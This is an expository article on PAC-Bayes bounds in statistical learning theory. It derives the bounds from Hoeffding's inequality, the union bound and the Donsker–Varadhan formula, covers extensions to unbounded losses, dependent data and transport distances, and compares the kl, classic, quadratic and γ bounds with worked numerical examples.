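# PAC-Bayes bounds and learning by minimising them

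## Training loss, population loss and randomised predictors

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit, computable from the training data, on a learned predictor's average error on new data. Learning produces a probability distribution over prediction rules, and the predictor draws a rule at random from this distribution for each new input. The limit depends on how well those rules do on the training data and on how far the distribution is from a reference distribution chosen without looking at that data. Because the limit holds for every distribution at once, one can train a predictor by searching for the distribution that minimises it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. Bayes refers to Bayesian statistics, though the connection is looser than the name suggests.

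### Examples, hypotheses and losses

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, illustrates the setting with an underwater camera that photographs whatever swims through a narrow strait. To count the seabass, someone labels a batch of pictures by hand as seabass or not and gives the batch to a learning algorithm, which returns a rule for labelling later pictures. Each labelled picture is an example. A hypothesis is one fixed rule from pictures to labels, such as a line through a chart of object size against brightness, with "seabass" on one side, or a neural network with particular weights.

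A loss function scores each prediction with a number between 0 and 1. In classification the loss is usually 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. The empirical loss L̂(h) of a hypothesis h is its average loss on the n examples we have, which we can compute. The population loss L(h), often called the risk, is its average loss on new examples from the same source. L(h) is what matters when we use h to make predictions, but we can't compute it because we don't know the source exactly.

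The assumption that all examples, old and new, come independently from one unchanging source connects training loss to population loss. Sterkenburg notes that the theory applies to a problem only as far as this assumption is plausible, and that a shift in the source after training undermines it. If the owners move the camera to another river, L(h) is still the expected loss at the first river.

### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

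If a hypothesis h is fixed before the sample is drawn, its empirical loss is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean L(h). Such an average is unlikely to be far from its mean, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it differs by more than a given amount.

The derivation, as Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, sets it out, starts from a lemma of Hoeffding's: for every t > 0, the average over samples of exp(tn(L(h) − L̂(h))) is at most exp(nt²/8). Markov's inequality then comes in, by which a non-negative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Together they show that L(h) exceeds L̂(h) by more than s with probability at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). The number t is free, and t = 4s makes the expression smallest, which leaves exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for s gives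 Hoeffding's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The confidence parameter δ is an upper bound on the probability, over samples, that the inequality fails. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.039, and four times as many examples would halve it.

That probability is over the draw of the sample. Sterkenburg warns that a guarantee made before sampling does not by itself show that this particular hypothesis, with its low training error on this particular sample, probably has a low population loss. That conclusion needs a further argument, such as Neyman's that a person who always acts on such bounds will rarely go wrong.

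### Picking the best of many

A learning algorithm picks a hypothesis that does well on the data, so Hoeffding's bound, which requires a hypothesis fixed in advance, does not cover the result. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

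Hoeffding's bound can fail on almost every sample if the rule is chosen using that sample. Suppose there are 1,000 rules whose answers are independent of the truth and of one another, so that each is right half the time, and suppose the sample has ten examples. At δ = 0.05 Hoeffding's term is 0.387, so the bound is false for any rule that makes at most one mistake on the sample. A single rule fixed in advance does that with probability 11/1,024, about 1%, which is within the 5% allowed. But at least one of the 1,000 rules does it in all but about two samples in 100,000, and the bound is then false for the rule with the lowest empirical loss.

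The union bound repairs this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if the limit for each of M hypotheses fails with probability at most δ/M, the probability that any of the M limits fails is at most δ. Putting δ/M in place of δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M hypotheses together,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ).

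The limit holds for all the rules at once, so it holds for whichever one is chosen using the data. For the 1,000 useless rules, the added term rises to 0.70, which makes the limit valid again but not very useful.

Alquier gives a more favourable example, with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a lowest empirical loss of 0.26. With δ = 0.05, the added term is √(ln(2,000)/2,000), or about 0.062, so the bound is 0.322. (He states it for a randomised predictor of the kind described below, but it also holds for the classifier with the lowest empirical loss.) If that classifier had been chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's bound would have been 0.299. Choosing among a hundred candidates raises the bound by only about two percentage points because the bound depends on M only through its logarithm.

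Alquier's second example is a small neural network for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels. The 10,000 pixel values feed 100 hidden units, and every weight is either −1 or +1. That makes 1,000,100 weights and 2 to the power 1,000,100 possible networks. Suppose that one of them classifies all of 10,000 training images correctly. The logarithm of M is about 693,000, the added term is √(693,220/20,000), and the limit on the error rate is about 5.9. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous, the usual word for a bound no better than the largest possible loss. Alquier prints 13.58, which results from raising the whole fraction 2/0.05 to the power 1,000,100 instead of only the 2. The slip doesn't change his conclusion at n = 10,000, but it affects his next remark, that the bound would still be vacuous with a million images. The formula then gives 0.59, which is below 1 but still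 worse than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin on a two-label problem.

The M hypotheses need not have equal shares of δ. Any non-negative numbers P(h) that add up to 1 will serve, provided someone fixes them without the sample: the limit for h may fail with probability P(h)δ, and the sum is still δ. The added term becomes

√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Suppose that, before seeing the data, we give one of the 100 classifiers half of the total weight and divide the rest equally among the other 99. If that classifier turns out to be the one with the loss of 0.26, its limit is 0.303, tighter than under equal shares. If another classifier has that loss, its limit is 0.324, only slightly looser than under equal shares. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, interprets ln(1/P(h)) as a description length for h, so the formula trades off a hypothesis's description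 length against its fit to the data.

Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, identifies two remaining weaknesses. First, the union bound is crude when many hypotheses have nearly the same losses, because it adds up their failure probabilities as though the failures never coincided. Second, the argument fails for a continuous set of hypotheses. If weights can be any real numbers and P spreads smoothly over them, each network has probability zero, so ln(1/P(h)) is infinite.

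### A distribution as the output of learning

PAC-Bayes bounds deal with both weaknesses by having the learner return a distribution Q over hypotheses instead of a single hypothesis. For each input, the randomised predictor draws a fresh hypothesis from Q and outputs that hypothesis's prediction. Its population loss L(Q) and empirical loss L̂(Q) are the averages of L(h) and L̂(h) over h drawn from Q. If Q puts probability ½ on a hypothesis with error rate 0.1 and ½ on one with error rate 0.3, the randomised predictor errs 20% of the time. Letting the hypotheses vote instead gives a single deterministic rule, whose error rate can be different.

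The reference distribution P, fixed independently of the examples on which one evaluates the bound, is the prior. The distribution Q, which may depend on those examples in any way at all, is the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far Q lies from P. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

with an integral over densities in place of the sum when the hypotheses form a continuum. Natural logarithms give the answer in units called nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same.

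With four hypotheses and a prior P that gives each of them ¼, a posterior Q with all its weight on one hypothesis has a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Splitting the weight evenly between two hypotheses gives ln 2, or 0.69, and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45. The divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to a hypothesis that has none under P. With M hypotheses and a uniform prior, a posterior concentrated on one of them has a divergence of exactly ln M, as in the union bound, and one spread evenly over k of them has a divergence of ln(M/k). So when many hypotheses fit the data about equally well, a distribution over all of them has a smaller penalty than any single one, which makes the first of van Erven's two weaknesses an advantage.

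The PAC-Bayes bound requires a prior P that is fixed before the n training examples are drawn. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, every posterior Q simultaneously has a population loss L(Q) that is at most its training loss L̂(Q) plus a penalty. The penalty grows with KL(Q‖P) and ln(1/δ) and shrinks as n grows. Its form differs between versions of the bound, and the proof for arbitrary sets of hypotheses needs a tool beyond the union bound. The posterior may depend on the sample. Because the guarantee covers every posterior at once, it also covers one that an algorithm finds by searching extensively in the data.

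For neural networks and other models with real-valued weights, the most common choice is to make both distributions Gaussian. Let P have its centre at zero, with standard deviation σ for each of the d weights, and let Q have its centre at a weight vector w, with standard deviation s for each weight. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) [ s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ].

The first part measures how far the centre has moved. The second depends on how much narrower or wider Q is than P, and it goes to infinity as s goes to zero, which is the same problem that arises for single networks in a continuous set. For a million weights, the second part is about 10,400 nats if s is nine tenths of σ, and 1.8 million if s is a tenth of σ. With 50,000 examples, substituting these figures for ln M in the union bound gives added terms of about 0.32 and 4.3 respectively. A useful bound for a large network therefore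 depends on whether most of its weights tolerate a lot of random noise without much loss of accuracy.

### How this prior differs from a Bayesian one

In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, and a fixed rule determines the posterior from the prior and the data. *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2019) gives the usual rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the observed data. Van Erven remarks that the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound need not reflect anyone's beliefs, and that the results hold however one chooses the prior and posterior. For one particular choice of loss, the posterior that minimises a simple PAC-Bayes bound is the Bayesian one, but the bound also holds for other posteriors.

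A PAC-Bayes guarantee does not assume that the prior is true. By contrast, McAllester cites 1995 experiments by Kearns and colleagues in which Bayesian methods tended to overfit when their assumptions failed. If P puts nearly all its probability on poor hypotheses, any Q that fits the data will be far from P, so the bound will be loose, perhaps vacuous, but no more likely to be false. Knowledge of the problem still helps, because a prior that favours hypotheses likely to fit well makes a small bound more probable. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) describes the theory as mostly frequentist, meaning that its probabilities refer to repeated sampling, and identifies its Bayesian side as the weighting of many predictors and the use of prior knowledge.

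### Origins

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) took the first step in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. Their bound depended on the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside the set of hypotheses consistent with the training data, with a larger volume giving a better guarantee. In the slides of a later talk, *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Shawe-Taylor called this the first formal link between generalisation and the Bayesian "evidence", the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

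*Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) gave the bound for a countable list of hypotheses with unequal weights P(h). It also gave a version for randomised predictors in which Q is the prior cut down to a subset of hypotheses and rescaled. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) proved a bound for arbitrary posteriors over arbitrary sets of hypotheses, including continuous ones.

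Learning by minimising the bound is an early idea. In the 2003 paper, the journal version of the 1999 one, McAllester observes that the inequality for a countable list of hypotheses justifies an algorithm that selects the hypothesis with the smallest right-hand side, and he then derives the posterior that minimises the general bound. He also points to an advantage over earlier results that bounded the loss in terms of unknown quantities. Here the right-hand side can be computed from the sample, so the algorithm can output a guarantee together with its hypothesis. The guarantee holds even if the search stops short of the minimum, because the inequality holds for every hypothesis at once.

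## Where the KL penalty comes from

The union bound charges a hypothesis ln(1/P(h)), which is infinite when the prior spreads smoothly over a continuum. The simplest PAC-Bayes bound charges the whole distribution Q instead. Before seeing any data, fix a prior P, a sample size n, a confidence parameter δ and a number λ > 0, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

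L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

Alquier credits the bound to Olivier Catoni and proves it with Hoeffding's lemma, Markov's inequality and a formula for passing from one distribution to another. The parameter λ controls how heavily the bound penalises divergence. With 10,000 examples and λ = 1,000, each nat of divergence adds 0.001 to the bound, and the term λ/(8n) adds 0.0125 whatever Q is. A larger λ reduces the penalty on divergence but raises that fixed term.

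### From one hypothesis to the whole prior

Take a single hypothesis h, chosen without the data, and call L(h) − L̂(h) its gap. The gap is positive when the training loss flatters the hypothesis. Hoeffding's lemma, with t = λ/n, limits the average of an exponential of the gap. Writing E_S for the average over samples,

E_S[ exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h))) ] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

The exponential gives large gaps much more weight in the average. In the example above, the right-hand side is e^12.5, but a sample with a gap of 0.1 contributes e^100 to the average, so such samples must be extremely rare.

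The right-hand side is the same for every h, so the inequality survives if we average both sides over hypotheses drawn from P. This gives an average over hypotheses of an average over samples. Because P does not depend on the sample, the two averages can change places. For each sample S, define

G(S) = E_{h∼P}[ exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h))) ].

After the exchange, the inequality becomes E_S[G(S)] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)). G(S) is a single number for each sample, and it is large when the prior gives noticeable weight to hypotheses whose loss on the sample is well below their true loss L(h). We cannot compute G(S) because L(h) is unknown, but the inequality bounds its average over samples.

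### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

G(S) is an average under P, and the bound concerns averages under Q. Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan supplied the link in 1975, and Solomon Kullback had the finite case earlier. For any bounded function g of the hypothesis,

ln E_P[e^g] = max over Q of { E_Q[g] − KL(Q‖P) }.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Z = E_P[e^g], and let Q* be the prior reweighted by e^g, so that Q*(h) = P(h)e^{g(h)}/Z. Writing out the definition of KL(Q‖Q*) for any Q with a finite divergence from P gives

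KL(Q‖Q*) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[g] + ln Z.

KL(Q‖Q*) is never negative, so E_Q[g] − KL(Q‖P) is at most ln Z. The two are equal when Q = Q*, because KL(Q‖Q*) is then zero.

Suppose there are four hypotheses with equal prior weights, and g is 2 for the first and 0 for the others. We want the Q that maximises its average of g minus KL(Q‖P). Leaving Q equal to P gives an average of 0.5 and a divergence of 0, for a difference of 0.5. Moving all the weight to the first hypothesis gives an average of 2 and a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39, for a difference of 0.61. The best choice puts 0.71 on the first hypothesis and about 0.10 on each of the others, which gives an average of 1.42, a divergence of 0.47 and a difference of 0.95. This maximum equals the logarithm of the prior average of e^g. For any g, Q can raise its average of g above the prior average only by moving away from P, and the KL divergence penalises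 that move.

Now let g(h) = λ(L(h) − L̂(h)). The formula turns ln G(S) into the largest value, over all Q, of λ(L(Q) − L̂(Q)) − KL(Q‖P). By Markov's inequality, G(S) exceeds exp(λ²/(8n))/δ with probability at most δ. On every other sample, and for every Q,

λ(L(Q) − L̂(Q)) − KL(Q‖P) ≤ λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ).

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives the bound.

With n = 10,000, λ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, G(S) is at most e^15.5 on at least 95% of samples. On those samples, Markov's inequality applied to the prior shows that hypotheses with a gap of 0.1 or more have a total prior probability of at most e^−84.5, or about 2 in 10^37. A flexible learner may well find them, because even a set this improbable can contain many hypotheses when the hypothesis space is continuous, so the limit needs a penalty for posteriors that concentrate on them. A posterior concentrated entirely on a set of prior probability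 p has a divergence of at least ln(1/p), here 84.5 nats, which raises the limit enough to cover a gap of 0.1.

### Every posterior at once

The bound can fail only if G(S) is too large. Since G(S) does not depend on Q, when it is small enough the bound holds for all posteriors at once. One can therefore train twenty networks with different settings, stop each at any time, and report the posterior with the smallest bound, without changing δ. For this reason, van Erven describes PAC-Bayes as a continuous union bound.

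Only the posterior Q can be chosen after seeing the data. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) stress in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* that the prior, δ, n and λ come first in the statement, then the probability, and the choice of posterior comes last. So we can't look at KL(Q‖P) and then pick the λ that makes the limit smallest, though sharper bounds allow this with a small loss of tightness.

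Point masses lead back to the union bound. Under a uniform prior on M hypotheses, a posterior on just one of them has a divergence of ln M, so the penalty is λ/(8n) + ln(M/δ)/λ. The best λ is √(8n ln(M/δ)), which depends only on numbers known in advance. (Alquier prints it with the logarithm in the denominator, a slip that does not affect his result.) The penalty becomes

√( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ),

exactly as before. In the earlier example of 100 classifiers, λ is 247 and the limit is again 0.322. If five of the classifiers tie for the lowest loss, a posterior spread evenly over them brings the limit down to 0.315 with the same λ.

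### A prior chosen after the fact

Exchanging the two averages is the step that requires a prior independent of the data. Hoeffding's lemma holds for a hypothesis that stays fixed while the sample varies. If P depends on the sample, we have to draw the sample first and the hypothesis afterwards, and the lemma no longer applies because the hypothesis then depends on the sample. The Donsker–Varadhan formula and Markov's inequality still hold, so we lose only the bound on the average of G(S).

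Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, make this precise with a version of the theorem that allows any prior, including one built from the same data. In the notation used here, with probability at least 1 − δ,

λ(L(Q) − L̂(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( E_S[G(S)] / δ ).

This version covers one fixed rule for turning samples into posteriors, not all posteriors at once. The three usual assumptions, a data-free prior, a bounded loss and independent examples, are used only to control E_S[G(S)]. Without that control the inequality still holds but may be useless.

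A lookup table shows how badly the bound can fail when the prior depends on the sample. Suppose that half of all pictures from the fish camera show a seabass and that no new picture ever matches an old one pixel for pixel. After collecting 10,000 labelled pictures, we choose the rule that gives the stored label for a stored picture and answers "not seabass" for any other. Its training loss is zero, but it is wrong on half of all new pictures. Let the prior and the posterior both be the point mass on this rule, so that their divergence is zero. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 489, the formula then limits the population loss to 0.012, but the true value is 0.5. The limit is false on every sample, when it should be false on at most 5% of them. For a prior chosen without looking at the sample, the average of G(S) could not exceed 20 at this λ, but here G(S) is e^245 every time.

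When the prior doesn't depend on the sample, memorising the sample incurs a KL penalty. There are finitely many possible pictures of a given size, so let P be uniform over all the ways of labelling every one of them, and let Q be uniform over the labellings that agree with the sample. Each labelled picture halves the number of labellings left, so KL(Q‖P) is n ln 2, or about 6,931 nats for 10,000 pictures. The training loss is still zero, but even with the best λ the bound on the error is 0.59. This bound is correct, since Q errs on about half of new pictures, but it is useless. One can still use data to build a prior by splitting the sample or adding a correction to the bound.

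### What the guarantee covers

Suppose someone computes a limit of 0.08 at δ = 0.05. The 5% refers to samples. If many people each fixed a prior and λ, drew their own sample and then chose a posterior in any way they liked, at most about 5% of them would end up with a false limit. Sterkenburg's warning about Hoeffding's bound applies here too. Greater confidence raises the limit only slightly, by 0.004 at λ = 1,000 when δ goes from 0.05 to 0.001.

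The 0.08 is an average over draws from Q, so it doesn't guarantee that a single draw will have an error rate that low. If Q gives probability 0.9 to hypotheses with an error rate of 0.03 and 0.1 to hypotheses with an error rate of 0.53, the average is 0.08, but a user who draws once and keeps the result has a one in ten chance of getting a rule that is no better than guessing on a two-label problem. A guarantee for a single draw requires a separate inequality.

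Like Hoeffding's bound, this bound applies to new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the sample, because the proof uses L(h) only as the expected value of the losses on that sample.

Alquier points out that we cannot tell from a certificate of 0.12 whether more data would lower it, or whether the same set of hypotheses contains a much better one. Answering these questions requires what he calls an oracle bound, which compares the learned predictor with the best available hypothesis. Oracle bounds contain unknown quantities, so they describe a method's behaviour but cannot certify a particular predictor.

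### Losses with no upper limit

The proof uses the range of the loss only in Hoeffding's lemma. Without some restriction on the loss, no bound of this kind is possible. For example, a loss of ten million that occurs once in a million examples adds ten to the population loss, but a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no such example.

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) states the general form, which goes back to Alquier and others in 2016. In this form, log(E_S[G(S)])/λ replaces the term λ/(8n), and it remains to show that this quantity is finite and small.

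One way is to assume that large losses are rare. A loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ if, for every hypothesis h and every number t, the average of exp(t(ℓ − L(h))) is at most exp(t²τ²/2), where ℓ is the loss of h on one example. In words, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. For independent examples, a corollary of Chugg and colleagues then gives, for all Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ,

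L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λτ²/(2n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

Losses between 0 and 1 have τ = ½, which gives the original bound. The general bound requires a single value of τ, known beforehand, that holds for every hypothesis. In regression with squared error and unrestricted weights, no such value exists because the spread of the loss grows without limit as the weights grow.

Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Unleashed*, let the range vary with the hypothesis instead. They assume that the loss of h never exceeds a known number K(h), which may be as large as one likes for some hypotheses. Their theorem, with λ in place of the power of n that they use, is

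L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln E_P[ exp(λ²K(h)²/(2n)) ] ) / λ.

The new term depends only on the prior and K, so we can calculate it before any data arrive. When K is 1 for every hypothesis, the term equals λ/(2n), four times the λ/(8n) of the basic bound. The extra factor is avoidable because the proof places the loss minus its mean in an interval of length 2K(h), when an interval of length K(h) would suffice. Haddouche and colleagues also require P and Q to have the same support, which excludes a truncated Gaussian posterior under a Gaussian prior, but the Donsker–Varadhan argument requires only that Q put no probability where P has none.

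The more serious drawback is the average of an exponential of K(h)² under the prior. Consider predicting y by wx, with |x| at most B, |y| at most C and absolute error as the loss. The triangle inequality gives K(w) = B|w| + C. If the prior on w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average is finite only for λ below √n/(Bσ). With 10,000 examples and B = σ = 1, λ must be under 100, so each nat of divergence adds more than 0.01 to the bound, ten times as much as in the first example. With squared error, K(w) grows like w² and the exponent like w⁴, so the average is infinite for every λ. One remedy is a prior with lighter tails. Another is to dampen losses above a threshold, as Haddouche and colleagues do with "softening functions". For losses with heavy tails, they cite work by Alquier and Guedj that assumes only that some moments are finite and replaces the KL divergence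 with another divergence.

### Dependent and sequential data

The proof also uses independence when it applies Hoeffding's lemma. Since L̂(h) is an average of n losses, exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h))) is a product of n factors, one for each example. If the examples are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, each of which is at most exp(λ²/(8n²)). Independence fails in a weather record, where today's example depends on yesterday's, and in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the chosen option's outcome, so the data depend on its earlier choices.

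*PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) extended the method to such cases, with reinforcement learning among the intended uses. It bounds each factor given everything that came before it. Let mᵢ(h) be the expected loss of h in round i given the earlier rounds, and ℓᵢ(h) its actual loss. Given the past, exp((λ/n)(mᵢ(h) − ℓᵢ(h))) still averages at most exp(λ²/(8n²)), because Hoeffding's lemma needs only a bounded quantity and its mean. Dividing each factor by this limit and multiplying the results round by round gives a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its present value. An average of supermartingales under a data-free prior is also a supermartingale.

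Chugg and colleagues then replace Markov's inequality with Ville's, by which a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For losses between 0 and 1 they obtain the following theorem. Fix P, δ, λ and a sample size n of special interest. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every number of rounds t and every Q,

L_t(Q) ≤ L̂_t(Q) + λ/(8n) + n( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λt),

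where L̂_t(h) is the average loss of h over the first t rounds, L_t(h) is the average of m₁(h), …, m_t(h), and both are then averaged over Q. At t = n this is the original bound, with nothing lost. It also permits something that the original forbids, namely watching the limit as data arrive and stopping when it looks good.

One drawback of fixing λ is that the bound is looser at sample sizes other than the one λ was chosen for. For example, if KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) is 12.5, the best λ for n = 10,000 is 1,000, which gives a penalty of 0.025. With the same λ, the penalty at n = 40,000 is 0.016, while the best λ for that size would give 0.0125. The penalty cannot fall below 0.0125 however large n is, because the term (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ does not shrink with n.

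The other part is that the theorem now limits L_t, the loss one should have expected over the rounds already past. This equals the loss on future examples only if the expected loss stays the same from round to round. For example, suppose a faulty camera takes one random picture and then repeats it forever. From the second round on, the expected loss given the past is exactly the observed loss, so the theorem holds trivially and gives no information about any other picture. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be meaningless for badly behaved data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) surveys the martingale versions, including one that exploits small variance and one that allows unbounded steps.

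### Replacing the KL divergence

Some authors give up the KL divergence because it is infinite whenever Q puts weight where P has none, as any point mass does under a continuous prior. It also ignores how close two hypotheses are to each other. Two Gaussians with centres 0.1 apart and standard deviation s have a divergence of 0.005/s², which is half a nat for s = 0.1 and 5,000 nats for s = 0.001. A transport distance such as the Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other, and here it is 0.1 whatever the value of s. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024) lists as a major advantage of this distance that Q need not stay within the prior's support. Haddouche (2024), in *PAC-Bayes Learning From an Optimisation Perspective*, has the further motive that theorems about optimisation algorithms can feed directly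 into a bound that uses a transport distance, and the resulting learning rules can output a single deterministic predictor.

Any replacement needs a substitute for the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Amit, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use distances for which the substitute is immediate. The total variation distance TV(Q,P) is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same set of hypotheses. If a function takes values between 0 and M, its averages under Q and P differ by at most M·TV(Q,P). They apply this to the squared gap. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the gap is at most u in size for all hypotheses together. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

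L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ √( u²·TV(Q,P) + ln(2n/δ)/(2(n − 1)) ).

The total variation bound of Amit and colleagues depends on u, a uniform bound of the kind PAC-Bayes methods let one avoid. For large neural networks, the known values of u are far above 1. A point mass has a total variation distance of 1 from a continuous prior, so the theorem applies to it but gives essentially nothing beyond u. The Wasserstein version does better for deterministic predictors that end up near the prior. In a simulated linear regression where prior and posterior were both point masses, it clearly improved on the uniform bound, while the KL bound was undefined. However, it requires the squared gap to change slowly as the hypothesis changes, and in the regression example the rate again depends on the number of weights. Amit and colleagues leave open whether such bounds can be obtained without assuming uniform convergence.

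Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, keep the KL divergence and weaken the guarantee. Their example is a learner that estimates the mean of a normal distribution by the sample average. Its output is a point mass, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many values, which the sample average almost surely misses, so the KL divergence is infinite for every prior. They divide the sample into blocks and, for each block, use the distribution of the output given that block alone, with the rest of the sample left random. This distribution is spread out, so its divergence from a suitable prior is finite. The resulting bound holds on average over samples rather than for most samples, and it depends on the unknown data distribution, so one cannot always compute it. They also prove that a high-probability version is not available in general.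 In some cases where their average bound shrinks like 1/√n, no high-probability bound that depends only logarithmically on δ can shrink faster than about 1/ln n.

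## The main bounds and how tight each is

The simplest PAC-Bayes bound has two drawbacks. We must choose λ before seeing the data, and the bound relies on Hoeffding's lemma, which allows for as much variance in a loss that is almost always zero as in a fair coin toss. Suppose we have n = 30,000 training examples, L̂(Q) = 0.02, KL(Q‖P) = 300 and δ = 0.025. Even if we had happened to choose the best λ, about 8,500, the simplest bound on L(Q) would be 0.091, more than four times the training loss. A better bound gives 0.047 from the same data and divergence.

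### The kl bound and its inversion

The better bound measures the gap between training and population loss with the binary kl, the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that does so with probability b:

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

For a gap of 0.03, the binary kl is larger near zero than in the middle of the range. It is 0.0121 between 0.02 and 0.05, but only 0.0018 between 0.50 and 0.53. This is appropriate because the average of many coin tosses fluctuates less when heads are rare, so the same gap is stronger evidence that two coins have different probabilities of heads.

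John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the bound in 2001, and Andreas Maurer gave it its present constant in 2004. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, state it for independent examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and a data-free prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ K, where K = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

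There is no λ to choose. In the example, K is (300 + 9.54)/30,000, or 0.01032.

The limit on L(Q) is the largest b for which kl(0.02‖b) is at most K. Finding it is called kl inversion. No formula gives b, but kl(0.02‖b) increases from 0 at b = 0.02 to infinity at b = 1, so we can find b by repeatedly halving that interval. At the first midpoint, 0.51, the kl is 0.61, far above K, so b must be smaller. The next midpoints, 0.265, 0.1425, 0.081 and 0.051, are also too high. At 0.035 the kl is 0.004, which is below K, so b lies between 0.035 and 0.051. Twenty halvings leave an interval less than a millionth wide. Its upper end, 0.047, is the safe one to report.

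For a neural network, nobody can compute the average training loss L̂(Q) exactly, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues draw m = 150,000 networks from Q and apply the inversion twice. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws, the binary kl between the sampled average and L̂(Q) is at most ln(2/δ′)/m. If the sampled average is 0.02 and δ′ is 0.01, the first inversion limits L̂(Q) to 0.0212. The second then limits L(Q) to 0.049, with a total failure probability of 0.035.

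### The classic, quadratic and γ bounds

Replacing the binary kl by something smaller and simpler gives a formula that we can solve for L(Q), at some cost in tightness. Pinsker's inequality, kl(a‖b) ≥ 2(b − a)², leads to the classic bound, which has the form of McAllester's:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(K/2).

For the example, this is 0.092. When b is larger than a, a refined version of Pinsker's inequality gives kl(a‖b) ≥ (b − a)²/(2b). Pinsker's own inequality has the same form, with b in the denominator replaced by ¼, the largest possible variance of a coin toss. The refined version is therefore tighter when the population loss is below ¼ and looser when it is above.

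Applied to the kl bound, the refined inequality gives L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(2L(Q)K), which has the unknown L(Q) on both sides. There are two ways to remove it. One is to treat the inequality as a quadratic in √L(Q) and solve it, which gives the quadratic bound:

L(Q) ≤ ( √(L̂(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2) )².

This comes to 0.053 in the example. The other way, due to Niklas Thiemann and others in 2017, uses the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. For every γ > 0, √(2L(Q)K) is at most γL(Q)/2 + K/γ. Collecting the terms in L(Q) gives, for γ between 0 and 2,

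L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q)/(1 − γ/2) + K/(γ(1 − γ/2)).

Thiemann and others write γ as λ. The bound for each γ follows from the same kl inequality, so whenever that inequality holds, the bound holds for all γ, and we may choose γ after seeing the data.

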